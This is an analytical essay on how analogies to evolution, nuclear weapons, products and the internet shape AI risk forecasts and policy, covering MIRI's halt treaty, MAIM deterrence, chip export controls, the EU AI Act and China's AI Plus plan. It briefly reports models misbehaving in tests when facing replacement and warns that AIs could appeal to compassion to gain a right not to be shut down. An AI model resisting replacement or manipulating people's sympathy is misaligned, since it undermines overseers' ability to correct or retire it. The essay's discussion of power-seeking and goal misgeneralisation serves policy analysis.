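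Critics of using evolution as a model for AI training, such as Steven Pinker, argue that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI has no such history. Pinker joked that we already know of one advanced intelligence without this defect: women. Carlsmith replies that the argument for AI power-seeking doesn't depend on AI inheriting human instincts, because power helps with almost any goal. For example, most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, even though most will never start a billion-dollar company.

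The second part concerns whether training produces the goals that developers want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want sex and status, and many use birth control. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved to hide in trees from predators. They became so attached to trees that, once past breeding age, they starved rather than leave them. Similarly, an AI trained on mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit may learn to look for green arrows, and go to the wrong place when someone moves the arrow.

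These cases show that selection can produce the wrong goal, but they don't show how often AI training will, because nobody was guiding evolution to prevent the error. Developers can search for situations in which an AI misbehaves, retrain it, and try to read its goals from its internal states. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that training AI not to seek power will be fairly easy. The book's near-certainty depends on these methods failing, which is a claim about AI research that the history of life can't settle.

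Even an AI with goals of its own might not compete with people as animals compete for food. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points to mutualism, in which two species both benefit, as bees and flowers do. AI systems currently depend on people to build chips and run power stations, while people want the work that AI does. But mutualism lasts only while each side needs the other. If AI could run the power stations itself, people could no longer rely on its need for them and would have to rely on its goals, which depend on how it was trained.

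### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky had little hope that researchers would solve these problems in time. On April Fool's Day 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). MIRI now campaigns for an international halt. Its technical governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025, and the book's website has a similar one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

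The website's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce these limits, which the drafters call their best guesses:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing AI with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report it first, and the agency can monitor, pause or refuse it |
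| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in sites that the agency monitors |
| Research on better training methods, better AI chips or new kinds of AI | Controlled or banned |

The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, or four years at a more realistic half speed. A secret project would therefore need many more chips, and the agency would track those from the factory onward.

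The ban would start below the level of AI that people already use, so nobody could train DeepSeek-R1 again, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would make an AI dangerous. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computation, so a limit on computation would slowly stop working if research continued. The drafts therefore restrict research too. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and track where they work, and the treaty would forbid publishing or teaching banned research.

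Enforcement would start with inspections. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and whistleblowers would have a right to protection and asylum. If a country broke the rules, others could impose sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on its assets. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or destroy its data centers by military force, even if it had never signed the treaty.

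Many of these mechanisms come from arms control, but supporters want to stop every country because they fear that a single superintelligence would be enough to end humanity. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They want the two governments to lead a coalition that includes nearly everyone, and they expect the halt to last as long as researchers need to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades.

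Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but defend this one because they consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. They list the ban's drawbacks as lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and investors, an end to the American lead, possible leaks of secrets and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the halt, so a government could support it without accepting the claim in the book's title. But enforcing the halt could mean bombing a nuclear power's data centers, which could start a nuclear war. That danger matters much more to a government that puts the chance of extinction at 10% than to one that is certain superintelligence means extinction.

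No government has adopted the plan, but the idea of a halt has spread beyond MIRI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. In September 2026, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for the AI race to slow down. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions.

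### AI as companion, creature or legal person

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, drew a much friendlier conclusion from the same comparison. In his TED talk of April 2024, presented in Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?*, he proposed "a new digital species" as a metaphor for AI. He told the audience not to take it too literally, according to Lifeboat's *Microsoft Executive Says AI Is a “New Kind of Digital Species”* (2024), and predicted that people would come to see AIs as companions. Suleyman's companions have no troublesome goals, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, who also call AI a new species, emphasise that its goals would differ from ours.

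In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith regrets that people who worry about AI see a new species only as a threat, when meeting another kind of mind could also be a reason for wonder and care. He describes a filmmaker who patiently befriended an octopus, and then Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right that bears are fellow creatures, even though they did not return his affection. An AI could likewise deserve moral consideration and still be dangerous.

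Anthropic has begun to act on that possibility. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. It can still switch models off. Its reasons included concern for the models' possible welfare and for safety, because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

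A legal right for AIs not to be deactivated would conflict with the proposed treaty, under which inspectors could order a training run to pause. Hendrycks warns that AIs could learn to appeal to people's compassion, and that governments might then grant them such a right. Suleyman also wants to avoid this outcome. In August 2025, he urged developers to build AI "for people; not to be a digital person" and to minimise any signs of consciousness (quoted in Willison, 2025).

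Utah has gone further with a 2024 law that forbids its government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, and lists AI with animals, plants and bodies of water. A legislator could support the law because they see AI as only a machine, or because they see it as a rival species that should not own property or sue people. The law limits only AI's formal rights. A company in Utah can still let an AI make all its decisions, as long as a human signs the papers.

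## Superintelligence Strategy: the comparison with nuclear weapons

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks compared AIs to a population of evolving creatures. Two years later he compared them to nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence to threaten the balance of power between states, and they want governments to plan for it as they once planned for the atomic bomb.

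*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a plan with three parts. The first is deterrence, which critics have concentrated on. The great powers would threaten to sabotage any project that could let one of them dominate the rest. The second is nonproliferation, in which governments would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards against misuse. The third is competitiveness, in which a country would take steps to stay strong as AI spreads, such as making its own chips so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off its supply.

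### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had a good reason to attack first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Suppose an American company is about to let thousands of AIs design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. If the company keeps control of the new AI, the United States may gain weapons that could disarm China. If the company loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Chinese officials have a reason to stop the project in either case, and American officials would reason the same way about a Chinese project. If each government expects the other to interfere, neither gains much by starting such a project.

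The interference would escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. Each government must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data center that runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor chips, data centers and the work of leading scientists, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also favor building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

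*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives practical reasons to take the threat seriously. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers prepare this kind of operation against rivals anyway, and a company that tried to protect against all of this would fall behind in the race.

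### What a weapons comparison does to a forecast

A forecaster who compares AI to nuclear weapons asks which country will have it first, because a weapon can change the balance of power while only one country has it.

Automating AI research could make a small lead look decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. At an ordinary pace, that lead amounts to six months of progress, but it would amount to five years if automated research let the United States do a decade's work in a year. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this possibility, which is a claim about AI research and is not based on nuclear history.

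Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that a short monopoly is decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. A defender of MAIM could fairly answer that the early bombs were few and that a superintelligence would improve much faster than the stockpile grew, but this answer again depends on how AI works.

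The comparison also adds to the list of dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear an AI that nobody controls. "Superintelligence Strategy" covers that danger and three others: a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus, a state that uses it to dominate the others, and a war that starts because one government fears another's project. Such a war could happen even if superintelligence were impossible, as long as a government believed its rival was about to build it.

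### The dispute over deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive, and a counterattack would get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four of these conditions and may lack the other three.

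Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because saboteurs can stop a project even if nobody identifies them. They describe the parallel with nuclear deterrence as a teaching aid and say that their argument rests on the particular features of AI. This reply answers the objection about identifying the attacker, but it gives up the most attractive evidence for the comparison, that nuclear deterrence has held for decades. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, however, MAIM's proposers wrote that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly had given way to the stability of mutual assured destruction, and that AI might soon follow a parallel course. The comparison made MAIM sound stable to a general audience, although its proposers don't rely on it when they answer specialists.

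Hendrycks and Khoja find a closer match in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, since MAIM also involves striking first. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three targeted countries had nuclear weapons. The United States also considered attacking China's program before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it. A forecaster who used these cases as a reference class would expect strong states to attack the projects of weaker ones. The cases offer little support for the idea that China would bomb data centers in the United States, or that the United States would bomb data centers in China.

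#### Red lines

A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research. They add that a threat can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

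Events in 2026 support the worry about thin slices. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged Anthropic in response to the acceleration METR estimated there. People still directed the research, so Anthropic had not crossed the line Hendrycks and Khoja draw. It is hard to say what a foreign government would see when Anthropic crossed it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the plan is circular. A government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to gain the right to inspect its rival's projects, but it needs those inspections to know when to make the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

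#### False alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses on what spies can see of a rival's AI progress. Counting chips and data centers can mislead them, because a better algorithm may greatly reduce the number of chips needed. DeepSeek-R1 cost far less to develop than comparable American models, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies can report it. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat all spying as theft.

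Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids and the spies correctly identify 9 of them. If they also mistake 9 of the 90 harmless projects for bids, half of the 18 projects they report are harmless, even though they judge 90% of all projects correctly.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that rivals would be nervous even without any doctrine. Still, a government that has publicly threatened to strike is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has made no threat.

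#### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If someone corrupts an AI model's training, its developers can go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but neither halted the other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so.

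How reliable the sabotage must be depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs wrecked its project. Racing is worthwhile if its chance of success, p, satisfies

100p > 10(1 − p),

which means any chance above about 9%. If the prize is worth 1,000, a 1% chance is enough. So the belief that the winner takes everything works against deterrence as well as for it. It gives China a strong reason to sabotage an American project, and it gives the United States an equally strong reason to keep going. A threat of war would raise the cost of racing much further, but it would also endanger the country that made it.

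#### Exposed or protected data centers

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND rejects the threat altogether. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants countries to make themselves harder to hurt, partly by dispersing and protecting their data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, and it too draws on the Cold War.

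"Superintelligence Strategy" favors leaving data centers vulnerable, because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while they are easy to sabotage. The Cold War offers precedents both for protecting data centers and for leaving them exposed. The superpowers put missiles in submarines so that the missiles would survive an attack, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missile defenses, which left their cities exposed. The right policy therefore depends on whether a data center is more like a missile or a city. It is like a missile if a superintelligence inside it could fight back, and like a city if its owner mainly fears losing it. Nuclear history does not show which of these will matter more.

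### Hatz's review

MAIM is one of many attempts to learn about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history used | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | The discovery of fission and the first plans to control it | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI |
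| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Work on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | Nuclear inspections and arms control treaties | Inspectors can check chips more easily than software |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a limit set in advance |

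Hatz's main finding is that researchers can learn from nuclear weapons even where AI is very different. Theories of deterrence give them precise terms for describing rivalries and the differences between them, and failed policies serve as warnings. Because statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, researchers can also propose something equally bold for AI without sounding absurd.

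This is a sensible defense of the comparison, but her method favored it. She included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so she was unlikely to find many works in which it offered no lessons. Her standard is also easy to meet, because a nuclear policy that would suit AI counts as a model and one that wouldn't counts as a warning. Some of the warnings don't need the history either. For example, it is obvious from how software works that inspectors will struggle to count the copies. The history is harder to replace as evidence of what governments will consider after a shock.

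### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States made the boldest such proposal. Its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The American report behind the plan had concluded that inspections alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

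The United States would surrender its bombs only after the controls were working, and it insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that a country will not accept a treaty on AI that locks in its rival's lead. This is a problem for any proposal to freeze AI development, including MIRI's, because a freeze that treats both countries identically on paper would still begin with American companies ahead.

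Zaidi and Dafoe, two other researchers in Hatz's review, also blame American secrecy, domestic politics and the unwillingness of states to give up sovereignty. A single failure isn't enough to tell which cause was decisive. Stalin already had a bomb program and might have rejected any plan that would end it.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By 1968, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared interest in restraint. If that requires each power to have dangerous AI first, as both superpowers had the bomb, the agreement may come too late if the first superintelligence could be fatal.

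### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using seals, cameras and dust samples. They work to a definite quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. MIRI's draft treaty sets a similar limit on computation, but its drafters had to guess the number.

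The agency's record is mixed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments gave it wider powers afterward. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency cannot punish violators and has to refer them to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. The agency probably deserves some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built bombs.

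Hatz found that most researchers who consider the IAEA as a model also stress its limits. AI changes quickly, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and governments do not agree on the danger. Another problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five countries with nuclear weapons from the full inspections it requires of everyone else. An AI agency with the same exemption would closely inspect countries that are years behind and leave out the United States and China, where superintelligence is most likely to appear.

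A better precedent for inspecting those two countries is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Under it, each side sent inspectors to the other's sites. Hickey, another researcher in Hatz's review, concludes from the treaty that inspectors need a visible difference between what a treaty allows and what it forbids. Inspectors could recognise different types of missile, but two data centers may look identical even when one is running a chatbot and the other is automating AI research.

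### Chips and enriched uranium

Many of these proposals depend on controlling chips the way governments control uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues make the comparison directly, and several researchers in Hatz's review use a version of it.

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A small number of countries with enrichment plants | A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, using machines from one Dutch supplier |
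| How inspectors find it | Radiation and traces in dust | Sales records, power use and heat, since chips give off no radiation |
| What separates peaceful from dangerous use | Most reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, bombs about 90% | Nothing in the chip itself |
| How much is dangerous | About 25 kg | Unknown, and less each year as methods improve |
| Using it from abroad | Impossible | Easy, over the internet |
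| Copying the result | Every bomb needs its own uranium | One trained model can be copied without limit |
| Disabling it from a distance | Impossible | Possible if makers build in location checks |
| How long it lasts | Hundreds of millions of years | A few years before newer chips overtake it |

The comparison is strongest in the first row. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can influence the supply without watching every programmer. With location checks, chips could even be easier to control than uranium, because their maker could shut them down if they were smuggled.

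The biggest problem with the comparison is that model weights can be copied. A company may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model, but a thief who takes the weights can run it on far fewer. Chip controls therefore limit who can train the best models much more than who can use them. Chips also have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, so officials have to judge what a chip's owner intends to do with it.

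### US export controls on chips

The US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are a partial test of the comparison. The early rules covered the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still rent them in a foreign data center. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) refers to "super intelligence" chips, using the US government's term for all AI.

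Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because chips might be diverted, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though most US-owned buyers there are exempt. Officials who control uranium have never needed a similar rule because nobody can enrich uranium by renting remote access to equipment.

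Limited evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers by months rather than years. Chinese companies were still only months behind the American leaders after several years of controls, but nobody knows how close they would have been with unlimited chips. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. Its success shows that clever methods can make up for some missing hardware, though its founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

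The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign data centers entirely. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the harm. The rule also leaves some access, because it covers only "significant" computing power and officials can grant licenses.

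How much an official values a delay of six months or a year depends on the comparison they started with. If superintelligence will let the first country to build it disarm the rest, a year could be decisive. If AI is more like electricity, China will get much the same benefits a year later, while American chip companies lose sales and Chinese ones gain a protected market.

The controls also have a different purpose from nuclear nonproliferation. Governments restrict uranium mainly to keep new countries and terrorists from getting the bomb, but China is already a leading AI power. The controls are more like an older Cold War policy. From around 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to try to keep advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. They hoped to stay ahead of a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

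Staying ahead can conflict with deterrence. Under MAIM, the further a country falls behind its rival, the more reason it has to sabotage the leader, and stealing the leader's model can reduce tension by closing the gap. If export controls leave China far behind, Chinese leaders will have more reason to consider sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors present competitiveness and deterrence as parts of one strategy, but a government may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

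### Where AI differs most from nuclear weapons

AI is especially hard to govern like a weapon because it has so many civilian uses. Limits on nuclear warheads take almost nothing from civilians, but strict limits on AI would take useful tools from hospitals, schools and businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose AI nonproliferation partly for this reason. Nuclear power is a better comparison because it also has civilian benefits. The researchers in Hatz's review who studied nuclear power regulation were fairly optimistic that governments could adapt the rules to AI.

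Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. If China threatened an American AI project, it would have to influence a company in California through officials in Washington, who may not know what the company's newest model can do. This difference would shrink if the United States carried out proposals for a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI.

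Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, while the two sides of the 2023 forecasting study still disagreed about AI's risks after eight weeks of debate. Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed therefore compare the present with the years between 1938, when scientists discovered fission, and 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard spent part of that period urging colleagues to keep their results secret, with limited success. Those years match today's uncertainty better, but we now know that the bomb worked, so a forecaster who picks them as the comparison has already assumed that the warnings about AI will prove correct.

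### American and Chinese statements on human control

In September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military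 SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping such promises, and an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second would technically satisfy them. The promises also don't address MAIM's central problem, because a country could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still let AIs design their own successors.

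## What laws and government plans compare AI to

Laws and official plans commit governments to more than presidents' summit promises do, because they come with agencies, deadlines and sometimes fines. If comparisons steer policy, the effect should be visible in these documents. A government that thinks of AI as a product should write product rules, and one that thinks of it as a bomb should build it in secret or try to keep others from having it. The European Union, China and the United States have published laws and plans detailed enough to check this. In many of them, the comparison fits the policy badly, and some comparisons reflect the institution that produced the document more than they describe AI.

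### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI mainly as a product. Under earlier EU safety laws for toys, elevators and medical devices, a manufacturer checks its product against technical standards and documents the result, and officials can take a dangerous product off the market. The AI Act applies this method to software. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and leaves most AI alone. Stricter rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or works as a "safety component" of a machine. Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to show that the system meets requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

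The structure of the EU AI Act implicitly compares AI to ordinary products such as toasters. It also implies a forecast that AI will suit product rules, which work well if each product has a known purpose, harm comes from particular uses, and the technology changes slowly enough for committees to agree on tests. ChatGPT didn't fit the first condition. The European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, classified systems by their purpose, but a chatbot that writes poems, software and medical advice has no particular purpose. Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for "general-purpose AI models" before they passed the Act. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the result a hybrid that still focuses largely on product safety and standards.

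#### General-purpose models and general-purpose technologies

The EU AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" means something different from the economists' similar-sounding "general-purpose technology". The Act's *Recital 97*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law, bases the definition on what a model can do. The term refers to a single trained model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

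A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is a whole field of invention that spreads across the economy over decades. A single new model can meet the Act's legal definition of general-purpose AI on the day of its release, before many people use it. An AI that only spots faulty welds doesn't meet the definition, though an economist would count it as part of the technology's spread. The Act's use of "general-purpose" therefore doesn't show that the EU expects AI to spread as electricity did.

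#### The threshold for systemic risk

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a phrase familiar from banking, where the failure of one large bank can bring down others. A model qualifies if it has a very large reach in the EU market or "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer has to reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

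The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* explains that computation stands in for ability because the full range of what a model can do may become clear only after people start using it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

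MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two limits, so it would break the treaty but not trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. A company that crosses the EU's threshold has to test and report but can still sell the model.

The EU's threshold will weaken as methods improve, just as the treaty's would. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the presumption would no longer cover it despite its being just as capable. Lawmakers foresaw this and told the Commission to adjust the threshold. But no adjustment can fix a second problem, which is that the definition measures a model against the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the group simply because its competitors improve. That makes sense if the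 purpose is to watch the leading companies, but less so if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a virus. A model with that ability is no less dangerous because others have improved, just as enough enriched uranium for a bomb is equally dangerous however much anyone else has.

#### Before a model reaches the market

A product law usually takes effect when someone puts a product on the market. This is reasonable for a car, because a prototype in a workshop can hurt few people. But Yudkowsky and Soares, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, worry most about AI that a company hasn't released, such as a model that designs its own successor.

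The EU AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before their release. It also exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own models, though models with systemic risk "should always" face the relevant duties. A regulator could cite that phrase against a company that used a powerful model only internally. The company could answer that its model was still research and so outside the definition. Of these documents, the Act shows most clearly how a comparison shapes what a law covers, because treating AI as a product determines when the duties begin.

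#### The delays of 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the dates:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
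| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made these changes, attributes them to the fact that technical standards were late and national governments were slow to prepare, which made compliance harder than expected. Cooley adds that companies and member states had complained about the pace. None of these reasons involves a new view of what AI resembles or how fast it is improving.

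The changes strengthened the comparison with products. Makers of machinery with AI in it now mostly follow the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The new law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient doesn't count as high-risk. The EU became stricter in one area by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. It justified the ban by citing harm that had already happened through the widespread use of such systems.

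### China's AI Plus plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, compares AI with the internet in the name of its plan. In 2015 it launched "Internet Plus", a campaign to get traditional industries online, and in 2025 it published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually known as AI Plus. The plan also refers to "revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and to changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes move a society from one economic era to the next, so this is roughly the Chinese Communist Party's way of predicting another industrial revolution.

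The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The plan therefore assumes that AI will spread much more like the smartphone than like the electric motor, which American factories took about three decades to adopt.

The State Council doesn't define the rate. Its smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances and watches with AI in them. If nine in ten adults bought a phone with an AI assistant while one factory in ten reorganised its work around AI, China would have either met its 2030 target or barely begun, depending on what officials count. Counting purchases would also have included the factory owners who attached a big electric motor to their old belts as adopters of electricity.

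Most of the policies would also help with the slower kind of change. The State Council calls for AI teaching at every level of education, sites where industries can try out AI applications, shared computing power, government purchasing and tolerance for failed experiments. Universities may give students credit for work on open-source AI. Separate plans followed for manufacturing, energy and education. In the manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, the government promises to select 1,000 companies as models for the rest.

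The plan's short section on risk covers opaque models, false answers and bias, and calls for monitoring and an emergency response system. Elsewhere the plan tells officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to direct innovation toward work that creates jobs.

#### Ding's theory of diffusion

The best-known argument that a plan like this could matter more than inventing the best model comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country becomes the leading economy by spreading general-purpose technologies widely rather than by dominating the most advanced new industries. Above all, it needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

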